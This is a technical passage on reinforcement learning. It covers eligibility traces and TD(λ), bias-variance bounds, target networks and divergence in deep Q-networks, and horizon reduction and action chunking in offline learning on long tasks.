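In practice, TD(λ) changes the values at every step, so it matches the lambda-return only approximately. *Effective Multi-step Temporal-Difference Learning for Non-Linear Function Approximation* (2016) proves that the mismatch, as a share of the total change in the weights, vanishes as the step size goes to zero. On the random walk, TD(λ) performed almost identically to the lambda-return at step sizes up to the best one for each λ, but much worse above it. Van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues (2015), in *True Online Temporal-Difference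 Learning*, note that a large λ combined with a large step size can easily make the estimates diverge, even on simple tasks with bounded rewards.

One reason is that the random walk revisits states. At λ = 1 without discounting, traces don't fade, so the middle state's trace reaches 10 in an average episode. With α = 0.2, the learner then changes that state's estimate by twice the TD error. An estimate that was too high is now too low by the same amount, and with a larger trace the error grows.

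Harm van Seijen and Sutton removed the mismatch in 2014. They started from an ideal algorithm that, at every step, goes back to the beginning of the episode and redoes all its updates with lambda-returns cut off at the present moment. This works for any step size, but the cost per step grows with the length of the episode. True online TD(λ) produces exactly the same values at a cost per step close to that of TD(λ). With a table, it changes the trace of the current state to

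eₜ(s) = 1 + (1−α)γλeₜ₋₁(s)

and adds a small correction for estimates that have changed since the previous step. The factor 1−α keeps the trace below 1/α, so αe never exceeds 1 and repeated visits can no longer cause the overshoot. Van Seijen and colleagues compared the two methods on random prediction tasks, data from a prosthetic arm and an Atari game. True online TD(λ) often learned faster and never learned more slowly. The exact match holds for tables and for estimates that are linear in the features of the state. It does not extend to neural networks in general.

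### A bound on bias and variance

The random walk is only one task. Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, derived a bound that holds for any task with a finite number of states and rewards between −1 and 1. They assume that the learner works in phases. In each phase it receives m new trajectories from every state and replaces each estimate with the average of the m n-step returns. With probability at least 1−p, the largest error over all states then satisfies

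new error ≤ (1−γⁿ)/(1−γ) × √(3 ln(n/p)/m) + γⁿ × old error

The first term is the variance part. Its square root bounds how far the average of each observed reward can be from its expected value, and the fraction in front is the total weight of the n rewards. The second term is the bias part, which comes from errors in the old estimates. A longer window increases the variance part and reduces the bias part.

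The table shows this bound applied repeatedly with the settings from Kearns and Singh's plots: γ = 0.9, m = 3,000, p = 0.1 and a starting error of 1.

| Window n | Bound after 1 phase | After 10 phases | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The best window shrinks from 25 after one phase to 2 after ten phases and 1 in the limit. Relying on observed rewards works better while the estimates are poor, but the noise in those rewards matters more once the estimates are good.

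These are upper bounds, so actual errors may be much smaller. In the limit, the window affects the bound only through ln(n/p), which appears because the proof requires all n reward averages to be accurate at once. But Kearns and Singh saw the same pattern in an experiment, where longer windows reduced the error faster but left it higher in the end. They used a ring of five states in which the agent moves on with probability 0.95 and stays with probability 0.05, and two neighbouring states carry rewards of 1 and −1.

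This suggests starting with a long window and shortening it over time. In the ring experiment, such a schedule beat every fixed window, but Kearns and Singh calculated it from measured errors, which aren't available to a real learner. Zhao (2020), in *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning*, tried to avoid this problem with additional learners that estimate the quality of the update targets and adjust λ separately for each state. In three small tasks, this improved performance and made the choice of step size matter less.

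### When bootstrapping reduces variance

The bound doesn't show how much variance bootstrapping removes in a particular task. In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) answer this by comparing one-step TD with Monte Carlo learning for a tabular learner that trains on a fixed batch of episodes until its estimates converge.

In the simplest example, a shop tests 100 versions of a web page. A few visitors click through to the checkout page, and a few of those buy something. Monte Carlo learning estimates the value of each version from its own sales, which are very rare. TD learning multiplies each version's click rate by the value of the checkout page, which it estimates from the visitors of all 100 versions. TD learning gains by pooling the experience of visitors who started on different pages.

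Cheikhi and Russo turn this into an exact ratio. For a state s and a later state s′, they take the share of all visits to s′ that come after a visit to s. They then average this share over the later states, giving more weight to states that often follow s and whose next step is most uncertain. With enough data, the average equals the mean squared error of TD learning divided by that of Monte Carlo learning.

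In the corridor, the ratio is 1 if every episode starts at the far end, because the agent must pass through the earlier states to reach a later one. Bootstrapping therefore causes a delay there and has no statistical benefit. In the 19-state walk, the formula gives a ratio of 1 for the middle state (where every episode begins), about 0.62 for the states halfway to either end, and 0.24 for the states next to the ends. An agent that reaches the rightmost state may still move back through the other states, and TD learning can then use all the episodes that crossed those states without reaching the rightmost one.

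The benefit can be much larger for differences between values, which determine the choice of action. Cheikhi and Russo simulated a task with 120 steps and five possible states at each step, using 2,000 episodes. TD learning's mean squared error was about 5 times smaller than Monte Carlo's for the value of a starting state, and up to 100 times smaller for the difference between two starting states. In TD learning, two paths that reach the same state share one estimate of everything that follows, so any error in that estimate cancels out when one value is subtracted from the other. TD's error in the difference therefore depends on how soon the paths can cross, while Monte Carlo's grows with the length of the episode.

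All of this depends on how the learner describes its states. If the description of the checkout page includes the version the visitor came from, there is nothing to pool and TD learning gives the same answers as Monte Carlo learning. If the description omits the version even though it affects sales, the TD estimates are biased, as in Sutton's example of the board position.

### What n and λ leave unchanged

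With a table of values and data from the policy under evaluation, n-step returns have the same fixed point for every n, as the unrolled value equation showed. Lambda-returns share it for every λ, because they average n-step returns with weights that add up to 1. When γ is below 1, this fixed point is the only one, because the expected targets always have a smaller maximum error than the estimates they use. In the bound above, long windows have higher limits because the amount of data per phase is fixed, and these limits fall to zero as m grows.

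At γ = 0.99, Monte Carlo and one-step learners both end up giving the fiftieth reward ahead a weight of 0.61 in the value of a state, even though only the Monte Carlo targets contain that reward. The settings n and λ affect only how quickly information about that reward arrives and how noisy it is.

For the same reason, no choice of n or λ can make a myopic learner far-sighted. At γ = 0, even a trace with λ = 1 disappears after one step, because its decay factor is γλ.

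The fixed point depends on λ if the learner can't set the value of each state separately. Suppose it has to use one number for all four values along the path of action B, which are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. The best single number by squared error is their average, 8.60, and a learner with λ = 1 settles there. A learner with λ = 0 settles at 7.69, because only one of its four targets contains the reward and the other three are 0.9 times the shared number, which pulls it down. At λ = 0.5 the result is 8.10.

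John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy (1997) bounded the error for value estimates that are linear in the features of the state, in a continuing task with data from the policy under evaluation. The error at the fixed point is at most (1−γλ)/(1−γ) times the smallest error that the features allow. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 100 for λ = 0 and 10.9 for λ = 0.9. At λ = 1 it is 1, so the learner finds the best approximation that the features allow. The factor equals 1/(1−w), where w is the total weight that the lambda-return places on value estimates, so the guarantee gets weaker the more the learner relies on its own estimates. The bound covers the worst case, and the actual error can be much smaller. In the example with one shared number and λ = 0, the mean squared error is 1.8 times the smallest possible, while the factor at γ = 0.9 is 10. In practice, λ = 1 is often the worst choice because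 its targets are noisy.

### Data from another policy

Longer windows create a problem for off-policy learning. A one-step target for Q needs only one observed reward and the estimates for the next state, so it doesn't matter which policy chose the next action. Nine of the rewards in a ten-step target depend on later actions, which the policy under evaluation might never take. The textbook correction multiplies each step by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the chosen action, but the product of these ratios can become very large. If the ratio is 3 at five steps in a row, the product is 243. Retrace, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2016, caps the ratio at 1 and multiplies it by λ, so the trace never grows. The trace drops to zero after an action that the policy under evaluation would not take, and from then on the value estimate replaces the observed rewards. With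 a table of values, the fixed point is still the value of the policy under evaluation, so the correction slows learning somewhat but does not shorten the horizon.

### From TD-Gammon to streaming deep learning

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, was the first large success of TD(λ) with a neural network. The program played against itself and received a reward only for the result of the game, dozens of moves after most of its decisions. In its basic form, it looked only one move ahead and chose the move that led to the position with the highest estimated value, but those estimates were predictions of the final result. After 1.5 million training games, version 2.1, which also considered the opponent's replies, lost a 40-game series against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

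With a neural network, the trace holds one number per weight instead of one per state. At every step, the learner multiplies the trace by γλ and adds the gradient of the current value estimate, which describes how the estimate would respond to a small change in each weight.

Deep reinforcement learning researchers largely abandoned traces in the 2010s because a trace has to follow experience in order, and experience replay draws stored transitions at random. Atari agents that combine replay with multi-step returns store short runs of consecutive steps instead. Learning from experience as it arrives, without storing it, also turned out to be unstable with deep networks.

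Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, measured this failure on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks. When they restricted standard methods to one transition at a time, the median score was close to that of random play, even with the best of 30 configurations chosen for each task. They then built learners that use eligibility traces, rescale their inputs and rewards, normalize the activity inside the network and limit the size of each weight change. With one configuration per algorithm for all tasks, these learners often matched methods that store their experience. One of them, Stream-Q, a version of Q-learning, resets its trace whenever the agent explores, because the rewards that follow no longer reflect the best known action.

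The traces matter only in some tasks. When Elsayed and colleagues removed them from Stream-Q, performance fell severely in the Atari game Frostbite but stayed about the same in Enduro. Removing the input scaling or the normalization inside the network lowered performance just as much in Frostbite, so the success of these learners can't be credited to traces alone.

*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning in Robotics* (2026) examines the approach as a way to adapt robots that have already been trained, because tasks such as four-legged walking are still hard to learn from scratch without stored data.

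Modern networks usually train with a separate step size for each weight, which changes during training. Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that these step sizes must go inside the trace for the updates to match those of the lambda-return. The derivation above makes this plausible, because the update for a visit should use the step sizes from the time of that visit, but a learner that multiplies the finished trace by the current step sizes applies them to all earlier visits too. The learners of Elsayed and colleagues rescale the update after combining the TD error with the trace, so they give up the exact match to strictly limit each weight change. The four algorithms with traces that Elelimy and White tested matched or outperformed other streaming methods, and in most environments did at least as well as PPO, a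 widely used method that trains on short stored batches of experience.

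## Deep Q-networks on Atari: what a target network does to the spread of value

The corridor and the random walk were small enough for a table of values, but a video game has far too many possible screens, so the critic has to be a neural network. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) presented the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. DQN has a reward window of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, so its discount horizon is 100 decisions. It takes the value of the next state from a target network, a copy of the critic that stays frozen for thousands of updates. The copy slows the spread of value, but DQN plays much better with it.

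### The agent and its ablation

DQN chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it on the frames in between. The network receives the last four frames the agent has acted on and outputs one Q-value for each available action. The agent keeps its latest million transitions in a replay memory. After every four actions, it draws 32 of them at random and updates the network's weights θ once, moving Q(s, a; θ) toward the target

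y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

where θ⁻ are the weights of the target network. After C updates, the agent copies θ into θ⁻ and continues.

With the same settings for every game, DQN outperformed the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 games. On 29 games it scored more than 75% as much as a professional games tester. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball would destroy many bricks from behind. Mnih and colleagues plotted the critic's estimates during one such game. The estimate was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, about 21 just before the ball broke through, and above 23 afterwards. The estimate rose to 21 before the extra rewards arrived, although each training target contained only one reward.

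To find out which parts mattered, Mnih and colleagues trained versions without replay, without the target network and without either. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, lists the scores:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay raised scores more than the target network did in Breakout and Space Invaders. In Seaquest, the target network alone did better than replay alone, and adding it to replay multiplied the score by 3.5. These runs were a fifth as long as the main ones. Each score is the highest from repeated tests during training, across three learning rates, so the table would not show a later collapse.

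### One backup per copy

Between updates of the target network, the targets depend only on stored transitions and frozen weights, so the critic is solving an ordinary regression problem with fixed answers. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) equates each such period with one round of fitted Q-iteration, an older method that computes a target for every stored transition, fits a critic to those targets, and repeats.

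Suppose the first frozen copy outputs 0 everywhere and the critic fits its targets perfectly in each period. In the first period, the critic learns the expected next reward. In the second period, each target contains a reward plus the discounted estimate of the next one, so the critic accounts for two rewards. After m periods, it accounts for m rewards. If the first copy had output nonzero values, they would remain in the estimate with weight γᵐ.

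The earlier corridor example shows how much delay a target network adds. Its learner had a step size of 0.1 and needed about 100 episodes to carry value back ten states. If the learner updates towards a frozen copy of its table, refreshed every M episodes, each state closes a share β = 1 − 0.9ᴹ of the gap to its neighbour's frozen value in each period between copies. This is the original corridor equation with β as the step size and periods in place of episodes, so the average delay is 10M/β episodes, or about 154 for M = 10 and 503 for M = 50. A short interval adds little delay because the learner needed several episodes to absorb each change anyway. With a long interval, the learner spends nearly all the time waiting for the next copy.

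For a real DQN, one backup per copy is a rough rate rather than a strict limit. In the 10,000 updates between copies, it takes 320,000 samples from a memory of a million transitions, so it draws only about 27% of them even once. A table would miss the rest, but a network generalizes between similar screens, which makes up for many of the missed transitions and can carry value back more than one step between copies.

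### How many copies fit into the training run

The published figures are easy to misread because they use different units. Mnih and colleagues report training for 50 million frames, or around 38 days of play. But at the console's 60 frames per second, 38 days is about 200 million frames, so the 50 million must count only the frames on which the agent acts. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, used this reading when they reproduced the results, with 50 million steps of four frames each. At one update every four steps, that makes 12.5 million updates.

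The copy interval is 10,000, and Parr (2022), in *Paused Agent Replay Refresh*, gives its unit as training steps, which means updates of the weights. The run then has room for 1,250 copies. Since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for intervals in either environment steps or gradient steps, it is worth seeing how much the unit changes:

| Unit of the 10,000 | Updates between copies | Game frames between copies | Copies in the full run |
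|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 10,000 | 160,000 | 1,250 |
| Actions | 2,500 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Game frames | 625 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Even in the slowest case, a reward 100 actions away reaches the estimate after about 100 periods, which is 16 million game frames, or roughly three of the 38 days of play.

In Montezuma's Revenge, one of the games where DQN scored close to zero, the obstacle is that the agent hardly ever reaches the first reward, not that the target network slows the spread of value. As with prioritized replay, value can't spread from a reward the agent hasn't reached. Collecting the first key and its points takes at least about 75 actions, and copying the online network into the target network 75 times would carry that reward's value back to the start.

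In games with several lives, DQN's training does shorten the horizon. It treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode, so no value flows back from later lives. The shorter horizon seems to have helped. When Roderick and colleagues ended episodes only at the end of the game, scores in Breakout rose more slowly and varied more, and scores in Seaquest were lower throughout training.

### Slow averaging

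Many later systems move the target network a little after every update instead of copying it all at once:

θ⁻ ← τθ + (1−τ)θ⁻

*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) traces this practice to DDPG, a method for continuous control. The rate τ is small, commonly 0.005.

Suppose a tabular critic fits its targets almost at once. At every update, the target network's value for each state then moves a fraction τ of the way toward its value for the neighbouring state. This is the corridor equation with τ as the step size, so value needs about k/τ updates to travel k steps. At τ = 0.005 the lag is 200 updates per step, and a reward 100 steps away arrives after about 20,000 updates. With DQN's periodic copying, the same distance takes a million updates. Averaging would be that slow only at τ = 0.0001. If the critic learns with step size α, the total lag is k(1/τ + 1/α).

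### Why anyone would want the delay

According to Mnih and colleagues, an update that raises Q for one state often raises it for the next state too, because the two screens look alike. The target then rises along with the estimate, and the estimates may oscillate or grow without limit. Freezing the target breaks this loop for a while.

The combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning is known as the deadly triad, because value estimates can diverge when all three are present. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate it with a two-state example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. State 1 leads to state 2, and all rewards are 0. The learner has a single weight w, and its estimates are w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. The correct weight is 0. Suppose the learner updates only state 1, which makes the data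 off-policy because the agent also spends time in state 2. The target is 2γw, and the update is

w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w

For any γ above 1/2, the weight moves away from 0. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies the weight by 1.098, so after 100 updates it is about 11,500 times its starting value. Updating state 2 as often as the agent visits it would bring the weight back toward 0.

With a target network copied every 100 updates, w still diverges, but more slowly. Between copies, w moves toward 2γ times its value at the last copy, so it grows by a factor of 1.98 per copy. It needs 14 copies, or 1,400 updates, to grow as much as it did in 100 updates without the target network. Van Hasselt and colleagues make the same point about this example.

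Preventing this divergence takes more than a target network. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, prove convergence for several off-policy methods with linear estimates by combining an averaged target network with ridge regularization, which penalizes large weights. In the two-state example, a penalty of size η changes the growth factor per copy from 1.98 to 1.98/(1+η), so the weight shrinks to 0 for any η above 0.98. In a task with real rewards, the penalty also pulls the final estimates away from those the learner would otherwise reach. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* proves convergence without this distortion if the copy interval is long enough or τ is small enough. But the proof requires conditions on the task and features that the two-state example can't meet, since a longer interval there only brings the growth factor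 closer to 1.98.

### How often values diverge on Atari

Van Hasselt and colleagues also measured how often value estimates diverge in practice. They trained DQN variants on 57 games, using 336 combinations of settings with three runs of each. DQN clips rewards to between −1 and 1, so at γ = 0.99 no true value can exceed 100. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate exceeded that limit.

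No run diverged without bound, but 61% of runs showed soft divergence when the learner took its targets from the current network. Estimates often climbed above a million and then came back below 100. Soft divergence was much rarer with a target network, and it was also rare with double Q-learning, at about 10% of runs. Double Q-learning chooses the next action with the current network and evaluates it with the target network, which reduces the overestimation from taking the highest of several noisy estimates.

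One variant separated the two effects by reversing the roles, so that the target network chose the action and the current network evaluated it. This keeps the correction for overestimation but removes the delay from the values. The rate was 33%, so both the correction and the delay matter.

Longer reward windows also reduced divergence. Without a target network, soft divergence occurred in 94% of runs with one-step targets and in 21% with ten-step targets. Discounting probably explains little of this difference, because at γ = 0.99 a ten-step target still multiplies the value estimate by γ¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, compared with 0.99 for a one-step target. The main reasons are probably that each ten-step target includes ten observed rewards and that the network can more easily distinguish between states ten steps apart, but the experiment tested neither explanation.

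Runs with soft divergence generally scored worse, although some agents played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000. To play well, an agent only needs to rank its actions correctly, and an error that raises all the estimates equally does not change their ranking.

An agent may also have roughly accurate long-range values and yet fail to act on them. Roderick and colleagues point out that in Breakout the ball's direction doesn't affect the next few rewards, since the ball will hit some brick either way. It matters only for the tunnel, much later. The Q-values of the different actions are therefore almost equal, and a small error is enough to change the choice. Roderick and colleagues describe an agent whose average score fell from over 400 points to around 200 after more training.

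### Choosing the copy interval

A longer interval gives the critic more time to fit each set of targets but leaves less time for further backups. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, analyse this trade-off for a table of values. On average, the largest error after each copy satisfies

new error ≤ γ × old error + fitting error

where the fitting error is how far the critic still is from the correct average targets at the end of the period. If that error stays at 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the bound settles at 0.01/(1−γ) = 1. A short interval makes sense early in training, when the old error is large and even a rough backup reduces it. Later, the fitting error dominates, and the learner needs longer periods to average out the noise.

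Weissmann and colleagues conclude that the interval between copies should grow by a factor of γ^(−2/3) each time, which at γ = 0.99 doubles it about every 103 copies. Compared with the best constant interval, this removes a logarithmic factor from their worst-case bound on the number of samples. They also ran experiments on a grid world and, with a neural network, on Lunar Lander, a simple landing task. Short intervals sometimes failed completely, medium ones learned fast but stopped improving, and long ones learned slowly but reliably. Growing intervals made training noticeably more stable. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so these small experiments are the only support for using growing intervals in DQN.

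The interval between copies to the target network matters less for a learner that bootstraps less. *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared 20-step methods with copies every 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Long intervals hurt the performance of Retrace and two other methods more than that of plain 20-step Q-learning and the related method Sarsa, which both put less weight on value estimates.

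### Three-step returns in Rainbow

Rainbow, an Atari agent that Matteo Hessel and colleagues introduced in 2017, combines DQN with six extensions, including double Q-learning, prioritized replay and three-step returns. When they removed one extension at a time, the median score dropped most without prioritized replay and when one-step returns replaced three-step returns. The full agent did better than the one-step version in 53 of 57 games.

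Faster spreading explains part of the advantage of three-step returns. Rainbow copies its network into the target network every 32,000 frames, so value from a reward takes about 3.2 million frames to spread back 100 actions with one-step returns and 1.1 million with three-step returns. But the one-step version was still worse after 200 million frames and more than 6,000 copies, which was enough time even for slow backups. Soft divergence was also less common with longer windows, which suggests that three-step returns also help because their targets depend less on the critic's errors.

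A five-step version also learned quickly at first, but the three-step version was ahead by the end. Rainbow doesn't correct its multi-step returns for off-policy data, which matters more as the number of steps grows.

### Learning without the delay

Values can stay stable on Atari without a target network. In van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments, the configuration with the best median score used ten-step returns, uniform replay and no target network. It was the best of 336 configurations after fairly short runs, so its rank may be partly luck. Elsayed and colleagues' streaming learners also work without a target network.

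In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024), Matteo Gallici and colleagues went further with PQN, a method that drops both the target network and the replay memory. PQN collects experience from many copies of the game at once, trains on lambda-returns, and uses layer normalization, which rescales the activity within each layer of the network. It was competitive with Rainbow on Atari and up to 50 times faster than DQN in computing time. Gallici and colleagues also prove that this kind of normalization, with some regularization, can make off-policy TD learning converge.

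The two-state example suggests why normalization helps. State 2's feature is twice as large as state 1's, so an update that raises the estimate for state 1 raises the estimate for state 2 by twice as much. If all states had feature vectors of the same length, an update on one transition could never raise the next state's estimate by more than the current state's. After discounting, the target would rise by less than the current state's estimate, and the gap between them would close.

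Other researchers keep the frozen copy but get more backups from it. Iterated Q-networks, which Théo Vincent and colleagues introduced in 2024, train a sequence of value functions together, with each supplying the targets for the next. The last function can therefore be several backups ahead of the frozen one. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) briefly describes a 2025 method by Vincent and colleagues in which the current and target networks share every layer except the last. This saves memory and still suppresses divergence. Changes in the shared layers reach the targets immediately, and only changes in the last layer are delayed.

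### Old values after a change of task

Between copies, a DQN is like a learner with a fixed outside estimate. It can learn one new reward, and everything further away comes from the frozen weights. The next copy brings in what the critic has learned since, so the target network delays long-range value without blocking it. It also delays adaptation to a change in the rewards or the discount factor, because the frozen weights still contain values from the old task.

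In the earlier two-action task, action B leads to a reward of 10 on the fourth step. If that reward drops to 0, the estimate for the last state before the reward falls within the current period, because there is no later state to bootstrap from. The estimate for the state before it falls only after the next copy of the target network, and B's own estimate falls only after the third copy. If the network is copied every 10,000 updates and the critic fits each set of targets fully, the learner would keep choosing B for another 20,000 to 30,000 updates.

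In a full DQN, the replay memory would cause a longer delay. It holds a million transitions, and many of them still contain the old reward of 10. Replacing them all takes a million actions, which is 250,000 updates or 25 copy intervals. If the agent visits B's path at a steady rate and the memory turns over evenly, B looks better than A until about 86% of the old transitions are gone. Emptying or relabeling the memory first would therefore help the agent respond quickly to a new reward.

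Changing the discount factor is different because the agent doesn't store γ with its transitions, so the new γ applies to every target from the next update on. After m copies, the old values still have weight γᵐ. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 in a task with a reward of 1 on every step, the estimate starts at 10 and should end at 100. It is about 55 after 69 copies, and the weight of the old values falls below 1% only after 459 copies, more than a third of DQN's training run. If γ instead falls from 0.99 to 0.9, their weight falls below 1% after 44 copies. If γ drops to 0, the targets stop including the frozen values at once.

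## Long tasks learned from recorded data: where one-step bootstrapping breaks down

A DQN that overestimates an action usually corrects the estimate, because it takes the action and receives less reward than it predicted. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed record of earlier behaviour, so it can't test its estimates this way. Errors in the critic can then persist, and one-step bootstrapping passes them from state to state. In tasks that last thousands of steps, this can ruin the value estimates even when the dataset is very large.

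### A billion transitions

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data would let standard offline methods solve long tasks. It used four of the hardest tasks in OGBench, a collection of simulated robot problems. In one, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze, and in another, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. In the other two, the arm solves the button puzzle Lights Out, with 20 buttons in one task and 24 in the other. The agent has to reach a given goal in as few steps as possible, and the reward only signals whether it has arrived.

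Scripted programs generated between one million and one billion transitions for each task by wandering through the maze, moving cubes and pressing buttons at random. Earlier offline datasets typically held about a million. Park and colleagues also removed other difficulties by giving the learner exact positions instead of camera images and leaving out evaluation goals that might differ too much from those in the data.

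The experiments compared four methods. Flow behavioural cloning imitates the recorded actions. IQL and SAC+BC learn a critic by one-step bootstrapping and keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. CRL learns values without TD updates. None solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with eight cubes. Scores often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew.

*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) used the same billion-transition datasets for three of the tasks. The table shows the paper's success rates in percent, including those of its own divide-and-conquer method.

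| Method | Humanoid maze | Puzzle, 20 buttons | Puzzle, 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow behavioural cloning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IQL | 3 | 20 | 17 |
| SAC+BC | 5 | 19 | 11 |
| CRL | 62 | 1 | 0 |
| One-step TD | 3 | 19 | 13 |
| Monte Carlo | 79 | 47 | 37 |
| Transitive RL | 79 | 97 | 51 |

The one-step TD, Monte Carlo and Transitive RL learners differed only in their update rule and in how strongly the policy had to imitate the data, so the large differences in their results come mostly from how they learned values.

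Park and colleagues looked for other explanations of the plateau. The same methods generally improved with more data on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the scripts that generated the data did not cause the plateau. Networks with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, helped on some tasks but did not solve them. Transformers, more flexible policies, larger ensembles of critics and different learning rates did not solve them either. Training for five times as long helped in the maze but made little difference in the other three tasks.

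### The combination lock

To isolate the effect of the horizon, Park and colleagues built a small task called the combination lock. It has H states in a row and two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of -1 at every step until it reaches the last state, and rewards are not discounted.

Park and colleagues compared a DQN that used one-step targets with one that used 64-step targets, for H between 256 and 4,096. The data covered all states and actions evenly, so neither missing data nor exploration could explain a failure. Both learners had to represent the same optimal values, but the 64-step learner needed only 64 successive backups to cover 4,096 states. For fairness, they trained each learner on two kinds of dataset and kept its better result.

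The one-step learner's performance fell faster as H grew. Both learners had similar TD errors, but the one-step learner's estimates were much further from the true values, and this gap grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower updates gave little or no improvement.

A low TD error does not rule out a large value error, because TD error measures only disagreement with the target. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, make the relation exact for a deterministic chain of states with a known value at the end. Let eₜ be the critic's estimate at step t minus the reward and its estimate at step t+1. Without discounting, the total value error at step t is

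eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_H₋₁

If every e is 0.1, the estimate 1,000 steps from the end is off by 100, although no two neighbouring estimates disagree by more than 0.1. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they partly cancel, and the typical total is 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that this random model is incomplete. When they repeated the combination lock experiment with one-step targets, the value error grew by three orders of magnitude between H = 512 and H = 4,096. If the individual errors had stayed the same size, the value error would have grown by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, if they were random, and by a factor of 8 if they all had the same sign. The individual errors must therefore have grown too.

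Slow learning may be part of the reason. With a slowly averaged target network at the common rate of τ = 0.005, value would take about 820,000 updates to propagate across 4,096 steps, and Xu and colleagues trained for a million. While value is still propagating, the critic can closely match its slowly moving targets and still be far from the true values. The lock experiments show that one-step learning performs poorly on long chains, but they don't fully separate accumulated error from incomplete propagation.

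### Why the errors tend to be positive

In Q-learning, errors cancel less well than random ones would because each target uses the highest estimate among the available actions. Suppose two actions in the next state are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 11 in three cases out of four and 9 in the fourth, so the target averages 10.5. With ten such actions, it averages almost 11. If every backup adds 0.5 of overestimation, the total approaches 0.5/(1−γ), which is 50 at γ = 0.99.

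Robots usually have continuous actions, and the learner trains a policy to find those with high estimated values. The policy can choose actions that are absent from the data, where the critic's errors may be large. An offline learner can't try these actions and lower their estimated values, as an agent acting in the world eventually would. Most offline methods therefore penalize departures from the recorded behaviour or evaluate only recorded actions. Both approaches limit overestimation but don't stop errors from accumulating.

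### The bound for one action and for ten

Action chunking treats several consecutive actions as one decision. A chunked critic estimates Q(s, a₁, …, aₕ), the value of taking h given actions in a row. Its target combines h observed rewards with the critic's estimate for the next chunk, discounted by γʰ.

*Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) describes how backing up values over chunks of actions reduces the limit on accumulated error. If each one-step backup adds an error of at most ε, the total can reach ε/(1−γ), as in the analysis of copy intervals for target networks. With chunks of h actions, each backup multiplies the old error by γʰ instead of γ, so the limit becomes ε/(1−γʰ). For γ = 0.99 and h = 10, γʰ is about 0.904, so the limit falls from 100ε to about 10.5ε.

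This comparison assumes that a chunked backup adds no more new error than a one-step backup, which may not be true because the critic has to learn values for many more possible inputs. It also assumes that all errors push in the same direction. Song and colleagues' theorem instead covers random errors with mean zero and variance σ², and it bounds the expected squared error by σ²/(1−γ²). At γ = 0.99, the typical error is then at most 7.1σ. The same calculation for chunks of ten gives 2.3σ, so the improvement is threefold instead of nearly tenfold. The theorem assumes a linear update, so it doesn't cover the overestimation caused by taking the maximum over actions.

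### What chunking gains and what it costs

*Horizon reduction* covers any method that reduces the number of backups between a decision and its consequences. Longer reward windows also do this, but with off-policy data, a later mistake in the record lowers the estimate for the first action. A chunked critic assigns the mistake to the sequence that contains it, which often avoids this bias.

*Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) tested this approach, called Q-chunking, on learners that start with recorded data and then continue training in the environment. On OGBench, Q-chunking beat the corresponding one-step and n-step methods, with an especially large advantage when a robot arm had to move four cubes.

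However, the agent commits to a whole chunk before seeing how its first actions turn out, which can be a serious problem for a walking robot that starts to lose its balance. A chunked critic can also learn wrong values from the recorded data. Suppose a robot approaches two doors, one of which is open at random, and the recorded agent always looked before choosing. The agent turned left only when the left door was open, so every recorded sequence "forward, left" succeeded. The critic would give this sequence a value of 1, although a robot that committed to it in advance would succeed only half the time.

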